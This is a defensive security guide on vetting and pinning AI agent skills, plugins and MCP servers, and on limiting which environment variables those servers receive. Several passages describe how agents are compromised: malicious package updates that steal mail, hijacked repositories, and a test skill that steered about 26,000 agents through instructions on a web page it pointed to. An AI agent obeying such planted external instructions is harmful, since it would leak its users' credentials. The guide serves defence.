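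MolTrust concedes that a verified identity does not make a publisher safe. Its better argument is that attackers can easily replace an identity that is free, but not one that takes money or effort to establish. Verified identities also make it easier to trace an attack and to warn everyone who installed something from the same publisher. Verification would help against mass uploaders, who made most of the malicious skills in some counts, but less against hijacked accounts or a patient attacker.

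The complaint is correct about large catalogues, because a handful of maintainers cannot judge the publishers of 90,000 skills one at a time. But honest publishers lose little, since a community skill with a safe verdict still installs, and one with a caution verdict needs only `--force`.

Reviewing packages is much easier for a team than for a catalogue, because a team needs only the packages it uses. Workloft had four plugins installed, alongside 30 skills of its own. A team can keep a small curated collection, as Trail of Bits recommends, and control who adds or updates skills. This takes staff time, and people have to wait for new skills. It is still the better choice for a team with valuable credentials, because someone has looked at the contents of each package, and proof of identity is no substitute for that check.

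A team can publish its approved skills as a GitHub repository for Hermes to install from, but the repository starts in the community tier, and raising it requires changing Hermes's own code. The team can instead scan and review the skills, put them in a shared folder, and then add that folder to `skills.external_dirs`, a setting that lists extra places to load skills from. The folder should be read-only, because otherwise the agent can edit the skills in it.

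The Model Context Protocol project recommends that organisations with private MCP servers run their own registry, although it does not support using its registry software for this. A small team can manage with a file that lists the approved servers.

### A policy for a small team

*How to Keep the AI Agent Skills Inventory Honest* (Trent, 2026) recommends storing a team's skills in one Git repository, with named owners, a review of every change and a short security checklist. Most teams already have the tools for this. The following policy adds trust tiers and also covers MCP servers and plugins.

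| Source | Safe | Caution | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team member, with review by a second member | Allow | Allow | Ask |
| A publisher on the team's list | Allow | Ask | Block |
| Anyone else | Ask | Block | Block |
| An agent | Ask | Ask | Block |

"Ask" means someone other than the person who wants the package reads its files and the scanner's findings. For an agent's own skills, whoever is responsible for that agent does this reading. "Block" means nobody installs the package unless two people have agreed to a written exception.

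The policy is stricter than Hermes's about unknown publishers. It requires someone to read their packages even after a clean scan, because an attacker can test a package against a public scanner before publishing it.

The workload should be manageable. Suppose a team wants 50 outside packages a year, half of them from listed publishers. Someone has to read the 25 from unknown publishers. Workloft's rule blocked 41 of 107 harmless items, and at that rate someone would also have to read about ten of the 25 from listed publishers. That makes about three packages a month. A team that can't read that many should install fewer.

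The table needs a few rules to go with it:

1. List each publisher by exact repository or package name, and take the name from the publisher's own website. Record who added the entry and why.
2. Refuse any package that matches known malware, whatever its tier.
3. Approve one exact version. Each new version goes through the table again, and a listed package that has lost its usual signature or attestation counts as coming from an unknown publisher.
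4. Only reviewers may use `--force`, and they write down each use.
5. Trust a project directory only if the team knows and accepts who can merge changes into it. Members can still work on other projects without loading their skills.
6. Turn on approval for skills that agents write.
7. If a listed publisher is compromised, suspend it from the list until the team knows which versions are affected.
8. Read through the exceptions every three months. If one scanner rule causes most of them and has never found anything real, change the rule.

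## Keeping the installed version the same as the checked one

An approval covers only the files that someone scanned and read. If the agent later runs different files, the approval does not apply to them. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, where a system relies on a check of something that has since changed.

Red Hat's *Mitigate the Time-of-Check to Time-of-Use (TOCTOU) race condition vulnerability* describes a small example in a tool that tests proposed code changes. An administrator approved a test by commenting `/ok-to-test` on GitHub. GitHub's notification didn't include the commit (the snapshot of the code), so the tool looked it up afterwards, and the contributor could have pushed different code in the meantime. Red Hat added a setting that requires the comment to include the commit's hash.

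The packages an agent uses can differ from the versions that were checked, and the difference can last for months. This happens when the installer fetches a new version automatically, when a dependency changes, or when a package has the agent read instructions from a web address.

### A server that updates itself

Many MCP servers come with instructions to add an entry like this one to the host's configuration. The package name is made up, and a real entry would also contain the GitHub token.

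```json
"github": {
  "command": "npx",
  "args": ["-y", "@example/github-server"]
}
```

Each time the host starts the server, it goes through these steps:

1. The host runs `npx` as a child process.
2. `npx` looks for a copy of the package on the machine. Since the entry gives only a name, recent versions of npm also ask the registry for the current release. Some older versions keep using the copy they already have.
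3. If there is a newer release, `npx` downloads it along with its dependencies. The `-y` option agrees to the installation in advance, so the user sees no question.
4. npm runs any install scripts that its settings permit, and then `npx` starts the server with the user's permissions.

No step compares the new files with the ones the user scanned. With an entry like this, a user of `postmark-mcp` could have moved from the last clean version to the one that stole mail just by restarting the host.

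The same entry with an exact version differs only in its last line:

```json
"github": {
  "command": "npx",
  "args": ["-y", "@example/github-server@1.4.2"]
}
```

npm never lets a publisher reuse a version number, even after deleting the release, so 1.4.2 always refers to the same package. Writing `@latest` or `@^1.4.2` does not have this effect. The first follows the publisher's newest release, and the second accepts later releases that count as compatible. `uvx` also accepts an exact version after an `@` sign.

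The version number should come from the scan report, because an agent that writes the entry itself may choose a vulnerable version. In the PinTrace study, ten models given 1,000 programming tasks often pinned libraries to versions with publicly known flaws (Vaughan, 2026, *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*).

### The libraries underneath

Pinning an exact version fixes the server's own files but not the libraries it needs, which a package usually lists as version ranges. Molecule AI's documentation for its agent plugins gives the example of a plugin that requires version `^0.32.0` of Anthropic's development kit. That range also accepts later releases such as 0.32.1 or 0.32.9, so installing the plugin could bring in a malicious release published after the plugin's audit.

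npm installs the newest version that fits the range, and it writes ranges of this kind by default when a developer adds a library. Two people who install version 1.4.2 of the GitHub server a week apart can therefore end up with different code. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025), a study of npm, concludes that pinning only the direct dependencies is futile against malicious updates and can even be counterproductive.

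A lockfile closes this gap because it records the whole dependency tree. The server's author may well have one, but npm leaves the ordinary `package-lock.json` out of published packages, so it doesn't reach people who start the server with `npx`. They can make their own in an empty folder:

```
npm init -y
npm install --package-lock-only --save-exact @example/github-server@1.4.2
npm ci --ignore-scripts
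```

The second command works out the dependency tree and writes the lockfile without installing anything. The third installs exactly what the lockfile lists and runs no install scripts, so the user can scan every file before any of them runs. A few packages don't work without their install scripts, and the user should read those scripts before running them.

For each package from the registry, the lockfile records the exact version, the download address and a content hash. If a downloaded file doesn't match its hash, the installation fails. `npm ci` also stops if the lockfile doesn't match the project's list of dependencies, whereas `npm install` may rewrite the lockfile. Molecule AI therefore recommends `npm ci` for automated builds.

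The hash protects against changes that a version number would not reveal. A company's private registry might let publishers replace an existing release, or an attacker might alter the files on a mirror. But a matching hash shows only that the files haven't changed. Samy, a programmer who proposed a hash lockfile for agent plugins, points out that the user still has to review a plugin before pinning it.

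The host then has to start this copy instead of calling `npx`:

```json
"github": {
  "command": "node",
  "args": ["/opt/mcp/github-server/node_modules/@example/github-server/index.js"]
}
```

The name of the last file varies between packages. Hermes's malware lookup skips servers started with `node`, so the user should look up every package in the lockfile separately.

Python has equivalents. uv's lockfile contains hashes, and pip's `--require-hashes` option refuses any package without a matching one.

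### Pinning to a commit

Many plugins and skills are installed straight from a Git repository, where the full 40-character commit hash is the closest thing to an exact version. A branch name such as `main` points to the branch's newest commit, so it changes with every update, and the owner can move a tag such as `v1.4.2` to different code.

A commit pin works only if the host enforces it. On 17 September 2026, the security firm AIR disclosed in *Plugin4Shell* that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not check that the plugin commit they installed was the pinned one. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Ten days after the disclosure, Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found no fix for Copilot, and Google was retiring Gemini CLI for most users instead of patching it.

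To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to control the plugin's repository, which is what pinning is meant to protect against. AIR sells a marketplace for agent add-ons and says its customers were not affected. Digital Matters found a matching entry in Codex's public changelog, which supports AIR's account of the flaw. On a host without a fix, a user can download the plugin by hand, check that the output of `git rev-parse HEAD` matches the approved hash, and install from that folder if the host allows it.

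A commit hash also doesn't show who wrote the code. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Found a Way Around GitHub SHA Pinning* (2026), attackers have disguised malicious commits in GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs for repositories, in ways that pinning by hash did not prevent. Taking the hash from the project's own repository is therefore safer than taking it from a tutorial or a stranger's suggested change.

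### Noticing when a skill changes

Hermes uses the content hash recorded at installation to detect upstream changes to a skill. The command `hermes skills check` computes the hash of each skill's current upstream copy and reports those whose hash has changed. `hermes skills update` then reinstalls those skills, or only one if the user names it.

`check` is safe to run at any time, but `update` can install a version with a caution verdict without asking. It also fetches from the same source, even if someone else now controls it. AIR reports that 925 skills already in use were open to hijacking through takeovers of their repositories. A user should review the upstream changes first and then update one skill at a time.

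If the files on disk no longer match the recorded hash, Hermes treats the skill as edited by the user, and `update` skips it. Nous Research says this protects the user's changes. But the agent can edit installed skills too, so a user who doesn't remember making changes should find out what changed the files.

For skills stored in a project's repository, Hermes saves each scan result under the skill's content hash and rescans the skill only when the hash changes. This makes it practical to check every project skill before loading it.

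Even unchanged files sometimes need another scan, because scanners gain new rules. Hermes records the scanner's version with each installation, and `hermes skills audit` rescans all skills installed from outside sources.

### Instructions on a web page

If a skill directs the agent to follow instructions on a web page, its behaviour can change while the skill itself stays the same. Neither a version number nor a hash of the skill covers that page. In June 2026 AIR reported that a harmless test skill had passed every scanner AIR tried and reached about 26,000 agents, even though AIR could still change what the skill made them do.

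The Hacker News (2026) accepts the method. The scanners check only the files submitted to them, and others have independently shown that this leaves outside links unchecked. AIR is the only source for the number of agents and for the claims that some belonged to corporate accounts and that AIR could have taken full control of them. AIR was about to launch its marketplace at the time. In September it wrote that it had "seized control of over 26,000 agents", but the test collected only email addresses.

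The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* notes that Anthropic's documentation warns against skills that fetch content from external URLs, because that content can change after the skill has been vetted.

A reviewer should list every address in a skill and check what the agent does with the reply. The weather skill has to fetch a new forecast each time. The reply could contain a prompt injection, but the skill doesn't tell the agent to obey it. If a skill says "follow the setup guide at this address", the agent is being told to obey whatever the page contains. The reviewer can save a copy of the guide in the skill's folder, scan it with the other files and change the instruction to point to the copy. The reviewer should also pin any software the guide installs. If a skill can't work without live instructions from a stranger's website, the reviewer should reject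 it.

Remote MCP servers have the same problem. Red Hat (2026) points out that a server's owner can change what the server returns without a commit, review or automated test on the user's side. Pinning the server's address in a plugin does not prevent such changes.

The alternative is to check the text when it arrives. SkillGate can sit between an agent and its MCP servers and examine each reply before the model reads it. Yang and colleagues measured an average delay of about 0.8 seconds per skill file, or 2.2 seconds when a language model had to judge it. That is fast enough for many uses, but SkillGate misses some malicious skills, and it can't check pages that the agent opens with its own web tool because they don't pass through an MCP server. This check is a useful addition for servers that the user can't pin, but it doesn't make their replies trustworthy.

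| Package | What to pin | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Server started with `npx` or `uvx` | Exact version | Its dependencies |
| Server installed from a lockfile | Version and hash of every package | Anything the code downloads while running |
| Skill or plugin from Git | Full commit hash | Pages and packages that it tells the agent to fetch |
| Server in a container image | The image's digest, which is a content hash | Anything the code downloads while running |
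| Remote server | Nothing | Everything |

### What pinning costs

A server pinned to version 1.4.2 never receives the security fix in 1.4.3. *Pinning Is Futile* notes that developers often go a long time without updating pinned libraries, even those with known flaws.

Keeping the checked version installed has become riskier as people find flaws faster. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*, relays a report that Microsoft's September update fixed about 972 vulnerabilities, when the record two months earlier had been 570. Saini, in *Security and Vendor response*, describes the argument that attackers can turn a published patch into a working exploit within hours. Companies that sell early access to fixes make this argument and stand to gain from it, but it is plausible because a patch shows which code was faulty.

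Updating immediately fixes known flaws soonest, but it also installs any malicious release in its first hours, when a malware database is least likely to list it. If a user instead waits seven days before adopting any release, other people have a week to find malware in it, but every security fix arrives a week late.

Waiting before installing a new release protects users from attacks that someone discovers quickly, but it does little against a change that nobody notices for a month. Users who waited a week would probably have avoided the infected releases of Postman's server, for example. Automated services such as Amazon Inspector examine new packages, so the method doesn't depend on other users becoming victims first.

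For most packages, a sensible rule is to wait seven days before installing ordinary releases and to install security fixes the same day. An attacker can call a malicious release an urgent fix, so same-day installation should require a scan and an advisory in a separate database, such as OSV, that names the flaw and the fixed version. The reviewer should then update only the affected package in the lockfile.

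A fix is most urgent when outsiders can reach the flaw. A GitHub server reads text that strangers write, so a flaw in how it handles that text needs fixing right away. A flaw in a feature the user has turned off can usually wait for the next regular review.

The waiting period should cover dependencies too. npm's `--before` option ignores every release after a given date throughout the dependency tree, so a user can set it to a week ago when making a lockfile. pnpm, another installer for npm packages, has a similar setting, `minimumReleaseAge`, and uv has `exclude-newer`.

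Hosts from established companies are an exception, and updating them promptly is better than waiting for a security notice. Digital Matters found that the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 did not mention the fix for plugin pins, so anyone waiting for an announcement would have gone without the fix for about three months.

### A review schedule

The following schedule suits a small team or a careful individual:

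| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Every day, automatically | Look up every locked package for malware and known flaws |
| The day a relevant security fix appears | Confirm the advisory, scan the fixed version, and update that package |
| Every month | Run `hermes skills check` or its equivalent, and review ordinary releases that are at least seven days old |
| Every three months | Rescan everything with the current scanner, and remove packages that nobody uses |

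If the daily lookup finds malware, the team should stop the server at once. Under this schedule, an ordinary release reaches users between one week and about five and a half weeks after publication.

Most monthly reviews are short because the reviewer only has to read what changed. For an npm package, this command shows the differences between two versions without installing either:

```
npm diff --diff=@example/github-server@1.4.2 --diff=@example/github-server@1.5.0
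```

In the Postmark case, a single added line carried out the theft, and a line like that is much easier to notice in a list of changes than in the full source. Reviewing changes works less well for packages that publish compressed code, where a small edit can alter most of the file. The reviewer should also compare the two lockfiles, since a new dependency needs the same scan as a new package.

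Twenty installed packages that each have a monthly release would require 20 such reviews a month, which may be more than a small team can manage. The team can skip releases that contain no security fix and review several together later. If nobody has time to follow a package's security fixes, the team should uninstall it, because a pinned version that is never updated will accumulate known flaws, and automatic updates would let the publisher run new code on the machine at any time.

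## Choosing which environment variables an MCP server receives

A pinned server runs the code that someone approved, but the reviewer may have missed something, and honest code can have a flaw that lets an attacker in. How much an attacker can then steal depends partly on what the host gave the server at start-up. Most stdio servers read their keys from environment variables, and some hosts also pass the server every other key in the user's shell.

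### How variables reach a server

Each process has its own set of environment variables. A stdio server gets its set in these steps:

1. The host reads the server's entry in its configuration, which gives a command, its arguments and sometimes an `env` section with names and values.
2. The host puts together the variables for the new process. It can copy all of its own variables, a chosen few, or none. It then adds the ones from the `env` section.
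3. The host asks the operating system to run the command with those variables, and the new process gets its own copy.
4. The server reads the values it needs, through `process.env` in JavaScript or `os.environ` in Python.
5. If the server starts other programs, they normally get a copy too.

The host can withhold a secret only in step 2. If the host's programmer writes no code for that step, the server usually gets all of the host's environment variables, because most programming languages give a child process its parent's whole environment by default. The standard library of Go (2020), for example, does this on every system except Windows.

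When the entry starts the server with `npx`, npm gets the variables first and passes them to any install scripts it runs. Every library the server loads can also read the variables, including a GitHub token meant only for that server, with one line of code, and the agent's log will not show that they did. OpenAI warns users of its Agents API that code running in a stdio server's environment can read the credentials there.

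The server has its own copy of the environment variables, so later changes to the originals don't affect it. After deleting a secret from the shell, the user also has to restart the host, because every server that is already running still has the secret.

### Why shells hold so many secrets

Command-line tools look for credentials in environment variables with fixed names, such as `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` or `GITHUB_TOKEN`. To avoid typing a key into every new terminal, developers put an `export` line in a file that the shell reads at start-up. Anthropic's *Environment variables* recommends this for any setting that should apply to every session of Claude Code, and lists `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` among the variables.

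These lines accumulate, so a developer who set up a cloud account for a project two years ago probably still has its key in every terminal. Any host started from a terminal inherits the key and can pass it to an MCP server that doesn't need it, such as one that only converts time zones.

The variables a server receives can also depend on how the user starts the host. On macOS, an application opened from the Dock normally doesn't read the shell's start-up file, although some editors load it themselves. The same server might therefore receive nine secrets when the host starts from a terminal and none when it starts from the Dock.

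The remedy is to give each server only the environment variables it needs. The server then cannot leak other secrets from its environment, because the host never put them there. This protection works even if a scanner or reviewer misjudged the package, whether the server was malicious from the start, turned malicious in an update or has a poisoned library. It covers only the environment, so a server may still find secrets in files.

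### The filter in Hermes Agent

Hermes passes an MCP server a short list of its own variables: `PATH`, `HOME`, `USER`, `LANG`, `LC_ALL`, `TERM`, `SHELL`, `TMPDIR`, and any whose name begins with `XDG_`. These specify where to find other programs, the user's home directory and temporary files, and which language to use. According to Nous Research, Hermes removes all other variables unless the server's own entry names them.

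The following configuration has two servers, both installed from a lockfile as described earlier. The package names are made up.

```yaml
mcp_servers:
  github:
    command: "node"
    args: ["/opt/mcp/github-server/node_modules/@example/github-server/index.js"]
    env:
      GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN: "ghp_..."
  file_search:
    command: "node"
    args: ["/opt/mcp/file-search/node_modules/@example/file-search/index.js"]
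```

Suppose the user starts Hermes from a shell that also holds an OpenAI key, a database address and the address of a company proxy:

| Variable | Where it is set | GitHub server | File-search server |
|---|---|---|---|
| `PATH`, `HOME` | Shell | Receives it | Receives it |
| `OPENAI_API_KEY` | Shell | No | No |
| `DATABASE_URL` | Shell | No | No |
| `HTTPS_PROXY` | Shell | No | No |
| `GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN` | The GitHub server's entry | Receives it | No |

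The file-search server gets no secrets. The filter also removes the proxy address, and although that is harmless here, the GitHub server may need the address to reach the internet.

Hermes has a second protection for the token that the GitHub server does receive. If one of the server's tools fails with an error message that contains a GitHub token, a key in OpenAI's style or text such as `password=`, Hermes replaces the secret with `[REDACTED]` before the model sees the message. This prevents these accidental leaks to the model, but it can't stop a malicious server from sending the token elsewhere.

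### What the official SDKs pass

Most programmers who write a host use one of the Model Context Protocol's software development kits (SDKs), and the official SDKs have different defaults.

The Python SDK is restrictive. Its source code, published by Model Context Protocol, builds the server's environment in one expression:

```python
get_default_environment() | (server.env or {})
```

The SDK first collects the variables on a fixed list of safe names. It skips a listed variable if its value begins with `()`, which is how some shells have stored functions, because the maintainers consider inherited functions a security risk. The SDK then adds the variables from the server's own entry, which replace any with the same name.

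The TypeScript SDK has a similar list. According to Model Context Protocol's *client/stdio*, which covers the beta of version 2, the SDK uses this list if the host doesn't specify an environment. A host can still specify a much larger environment.

The C# SDK instead passes every environment variable by default. Model Context Protocol's *Transports* warns that third-party servers then receive variables such as `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` and `GITHUB_TOKEN`. A programmer can prevent this by setting `InheritEnvironmentVariables` to false and passing the result of `GetDefaultEnvironmentVariables()`, a list modelled on those in the other two SDKs.

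Users can't assume that every host isolates its MCP servers from their environment variables, because an official SDK passes them all on by default. Some guides, such as FastMCP's *Client Transports*, describe isolation as a security feature that the protocol enforces. That description fits the client included in FastMCP, a Python framework for building MCP servers and clients, because this client does not pass on the user's shell variables.

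### What the main hosts pass

**Claude Code** passes its servers the user's whole shell environment by default. The switch that changes this is itself an environment variable, `CLAUDE_CODE_MCP_ALLOWLIST_ENV`. When it is set to `1`, Anthropic says, a stdio server gets only a safe baseline and the variables in its own `env` section. A user can turn it on for every project in `~/.claude/settings.json`:

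```json
{
  "env": {
    "CLAUDE_CODE_MCP_ALLOWLIST_ENV": "1"
  }
}
```

An administrator can put the same lines in an organisation's managed settings, which override each user's own.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code connects to servers through the TypeScript SDK. That SDK passes only a limited set of variables by default, so Claude Code must be overriding that default to pass the larger environment. Servers bundled with a plugin can access the same variables as servers the user adds by hand, and they start automatically once the plugin is enabled. Without the switch, installing a plugin can give a new server every key in the shell.

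**Codex**, OpenAI's coding agent, restricts which environment variables a server receives by default. OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol* describes two settings for each stdio server. `env` sets a variable to a given value, and `env_vars` lists variables for Codex to forward from its own environment. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* describes `env_vars` as "additional" variables to whitelist, which is consistent with Codex starting from a short default list.

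The developers restricted the environment in May 2025. They explained in the commit that programmers commonly have sensitive API keys in their environment, and that a server should get one only if the user has configured it. They also credited Claude Code with the idea, which contradicts Anthropic's current documentation. Claude Code may have restricted the environment in 2025, but the current documentation is better evidence of what it does now.

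**Gemini CLI** removes variables that it recognises as sensitive and passes the rest. *Fix unintended credential exposure to MCP Servers* (Adib234, 2026), a contributor's change that the maintainers merged on 28 January, made this filter compulsory for all stdio servers. It also added `GEMINI_API_KEY`, `GOOGLE_API_KEY` and `GOOGLE_APPLICATION_CREDENTIALS` to the names that Gemini CLI never passes on.

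Google's automated code reviewer flagged the first draft because it let an extension's own settings, including sensitive ones, bypass the filter. Adib234 revised the code, and the reviewer then flagged it for withholding settings that extensions needed to work. The final version passes each extension's settings to that extension's servers. Users should therefore assume that an extension's servers can read any key they type into its settings.

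| Program | What a stdio server gets by default | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Python SDK | A short safe list | Add variables with `env` |
| TypeScript SDK | A short safe list, unless the host specifies an environment | The host's code decides |
| C# SDK | Everything | Set `InheritEnvironmentVariables` to false |
| Hermes Agent | A short safe list | Add variables with `env` |
| Claude Code | Everything in the shell environment | Set `CLAUDE_CODE_MCP_ALLOWLIST_ENV` to `1` |
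| Codex | A short safe list | Add variables with `env` or `env_vars` |
| Gemini CLI, January 2026 | Everything except variables it recognises as sensitive | Extension settings still pass |

Users of Cursor or any other host can answer the question for their own version by running the test entry described below. The test is also worth running on the hosts in the table, because defaults change between versions.

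### Allowlists and denylists

Hermes and Codex pass their MCP servers only the environment variables on an allowlist. Gemini CLI uses a denylist and passes every variable that doesn't match it.

A simple denylist searches each variable's name for words such as KEY, TOKEN and SECRET. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (2026) describes a filter of this kind that Codex applies to the commands its agent runs. If `ignore_default_excludes` is false, Codex strips every variable whose name contains one of those three words. The examples below compare such a filter with the Hermes allowlist.

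| Variable | Does it hold a secret? | Denylist on KEY, TOKEN and SECRET | Hermes allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| `OPENAI_API_KEY` | Yes | Withheld | Withheld |
| `DATABASE_URL` | Often, a password inside the address | Passed | Withheld |
| `SMTP_PASSWORD` | Yes | Passed | Withheld |
| `KEYBOARD_LAYOUT` | No | Withheld | Withheld |
| `LANG` | No | Passed | Passed |

An environment variable's name doesn't reliably show whether it contains a secret. `DATABASE_URL` typically holds something like `postgres://app:hunter2@db.example/orders`, where `hunter2` is the password, but nothing in the name indicates that. `KEYBOARD_LAYOUT` contains no secret, even though its name starts with `KEY`.

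Checking variable names for more words catches more secrets but also more harmless settings. When Hermes runs a script that the model has written, its `execute_code` tool checks variable names for seven words, including PASSWORD and AUTH. That catches `SMTP_PASSWORD` but also `GIT_AUTHOR_NAME`, because "author" begins with "auth". It still misses `DATABASE_URL`, which contains none of the seven words. The tool therefore has a second check, which passes only names that begin with a known safe prefix.

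An allowlist also withholds `KEYBOARD_LAYOUT`, so it makes at least as many mistakes with harmless variables as a denylist does. But the user finds out when an allowlist withholds something the server needs, because the server usually fails, and the user can then add the variable. Nobody notices when a denylist lets a password through, because the server still works.

Denylists are still useful when nobody can list in advance which variables a program will need. An agent's terminal might run any program, and a strict allowlist would break many of them. For a local terminal, Hermes withholds only its own credentials, such as the keys for model providers. Claude Code has an optional denylist that covers the agent's shell commands, hooks and stdio servers. When the user sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` to `1`, Claude Code strips Anthropic and cloud credentials, other variables that it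 recognises as credentials, and passwords inside the addresses of package registries. It finds those passwords by looking at the variables' values, which is an improvement on matching names.

An allowlist is the better choice for an MCP server. The server is a single program with a fixed purpose, so the environment variables it needs are easy to list.

### Counting what one server can leak

Suppose a developer's shell holds nine secrets: `OPENAI_API_KEY`, `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY`, `SLACK_BOT_TOKEN`, `STRIPE_SECRET_KEY`, `WEATHER_API_KEY`, `DATABASE_URL` and `SMTP_PASSWORD`. The host runs five MCP servers. The GitHub, Slack and weather forecast servers need one secret each, and the file search and time zone servers need none.

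Each secret that a server can read counts as one exposure. Under full inheritance, five servers can each read nine secrets, which makes 45 exposures. An allowlist that gives one key to each of the three servers that need one reduces the total to three.

A denylist on KEY, TOKEN and SECRET falls in between. It blocks seven of the nine secrets but passes `DATABASE_URL` and `SMTP_PASSWORD` to all five servers, which makes ten exposures. The three keys the user deliberately gives to servers bring the total to 13.

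| | Full inheritance | Denylist | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures in total | 45 | 13 | 3 |
| Secrets leaked if the GitHub server is malicious | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Secrets leaked if the time-zone server is malicious | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Secrets leaked if all five share a malicious library | 9 | 5 | 3 |

Under full inheritance, the time-zone server is as dangerous as the GitHub server, although the user probably chose the time-zone server less carefully. Each additional server adds nine exposures, regardless of what the server does.

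The allowlist also lowers the chance that a particular secret leaks. Suppose each server has a 1% chance of turning malicious in a year, independently of the others (an invented figure). Under full inheritance, any of the five servers could leak the Stripe key, so its chance of leaking is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. With the allowlist, no server has the Stripe key, and the GitHub token has a 1% chance of leaking. The expected number of leaked secrets falls from about 0.44 a year to 0.03.

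The allowlist also makes an incident much easier to clean up. If the weather server turns out to be malicious, the developer knows its environment held only one key. If the server had inherited the full environment, the developer would have to replace all nine keys, which could break other systems that use them.

The count doesn't measure how powerful each secret is. A token that can change every repository in a company matters far more than a key for a weather service, so a user with little time should first find out which servers can read the most powerful secrets.

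### Setting up one server

The following procedure takes a few minutes for most servers:

1. List what the server needs. Its documentation normally names the required variables. For a server written in JavaScript or Python, a search of its own code for `process.env`, `os.environ` and `getenv` finds most of the variables it reads.
2. Compare the list with the server's purpose. If a GitHub server's code reads `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY`, the reviewer should find out why before going further.
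3. Turn on the host's allowlist if it is off by default, and start the server with no `env` section.
4. If the server fails, read the error, add one variable to its entry and restart it. Adding five at once hides which of them it needed.
5. Use each of the tools that matter, because some servers read a variable only when the agent calls a particular tool.
6. Print the names of the variables that the host passes, and check that every secret among them is there on purpose.

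For the last step, the user can temporarily add an entry that isn't a real server:

```json
"envtest": {
  "command": "python3",
  "args": ["-c", "import os; open('/tmp/mcp-names.txt', 'w').write('\\n'.join(sorted(os.environ)))"]
}
```

When the host starts this entry, Python writes the names of its environment variables to a file, one on each line, and exits. The host will report that the server failed to connect, which is expected. The entry writes only names because saving the values would create another place to steal secrets from. It writes them to a file because the host expects protocol messages on standard output. The path needs changing on Windows.

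If the file contains `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY`, the host is passing the shell's secrets to its servers. One or two unfamiliar names are normal, such as `__CF_USER_TEXT_ENCODING`, which macOS adds. A host opened from the Dock may give a different result from one started in a terminal, so the test should start the host the way the user usually does.

The test entry has no `env` section, so it shows only what every server gets. On Linux, this command prints the names that a real server received, with the server's process number in place of 1234:

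```
cut -z -d= -f1 /proc/1234/environ | tr '\0' '\n'
```

A server started through `npx` will have extra names beginning with `npm_`, which npm adds.

The host's filter does not apply when the user installs a package by hand. Running `npm ci` in an ordinary terminal gives npm the full shell environment, and any install scripts get it too. This is another reason to use `--ignore-scripts`. A package that can't work without its install script should get a clean environment for the installation:

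```
env -i HOME="$HOME" PATH="$PATH" npm ci
```

`env -i` starts a command with no variables except the ones that follow it.

### When a server stops working

A strict allowlist sometimes blocks a non-secret variable that the server needs. Company networks are a common cause, because programs there often have to connect through a proxy and accept the company's own certificate.

| What the user sees | What is probably missing |
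|---|---|
| The host can't find `npx` or `uvx` | The right `PATH`, or the settings of a version manager |
| Connections time out on a company network | `HTTPS_PROXY`, `HTTP_PROXY` and `NO_PROXY` |
| An error about a self-signed certificate | `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` for Node.js, or `SSL_CERT_FILE` for many Python programs |
| The server can't find Java or .NET | `JAVA_HOME` or `DOTNET_ROOT` |
| The server starts, but every request is unauthorised | Its key, or the key under the name that this server expects |

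The entry for a GitHub server behind a company proxy might then look like this in Hermes:

```yaml
    env:
      GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN: "ghp_..."
      HTTPS_PROXY: "http://proxy.example:8080"
      NO_PROXY: "localhost,127.0.0.1"
      NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS: "/etc/ssl/company-ca.pem"
```

Some proxy addresses include a username and password, which makes the whole address a secret too. People may also be tempted to silence certificate errors by setting `NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED` to `0`, which turns off certificate checking. Anyone who can intercept the connection could then read the token.

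Passing the host's entire environment to fix a problem with one program gives every server every secret in that environment. In September 2025, fbricon (2025) found that the coding assistant Continue couldn't start servers with `npx` on a machine where the version manager asdf had installed Node.js. Continue was passing little more than `PATH`. The proposed fix merged in the host's entire environment, and fbricon saw no reason to leave the other variables out. But fbricon also mentioned adding just `HOME` and perhaps a couple of other variables, which would have been much safer.

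Other variables are dangerous because setting them, as a stranger's setup guide might suggest, could make the server run code that nobody scanned. `NODE_OPTIONS`, for example, can make Node.js load an extra file before the server's own code, and `LD_PRELOAD` does something similar for many programs on Linux. The source code of another MCP client, *zeph-mcp 0.20.0* (Andrei G, 2026), combines an allowlist of ten ordinary variables with a denylist of 21 names like these. The client refuses any entry that sets a variable on the denylist.

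A denylist makes sense here because the dangerous names belong to known programs and have fixed spellings. It can still block legitimate servers. One of the 21 names is `LD_LIBRARY_PATH`, which sets where Linux programs look for shared libraries, and the C# SDK's documentation lists it among the variables that some servers need. A reviewer who finds one of these names in an entry should check which file or folder the variable points to and who can change its contents.

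### Secrets in shared configuration files

An `env` section often contains the secret itself, so the configuration file needs protection. The secret is most easily exposed when a team shares its configuration through Git. Claude Code reads a project's servers from `.mcp.json`, which teams normally commit so that everyone gets the same servers. If someone adds a server with `--scope project` and a real token after `--env`, the token ends up in that file.

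The safer way is to commit the name and leave the value on each person's machine. Claude Code replaces a reference such as `${GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN}` with the value from its own environment:

```json
"env": {
  "GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN": "${GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN}"
}
```

Anthropic says that if the variable isn't set and the reference gives no default, Claude Code shows a warning and starts the server with the reference as plain text. The server then tries to log in with the text `${GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN}`, which explains some login failures.

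Codex users can get the same result with `env_vars`, since it lists only names:

```toml
[mcp_servers.github]
command = "node"
args = ["/opt/mcp/github-server/node_modules/@example/github-server/index.js"]
env_vars = ["GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN"]
```

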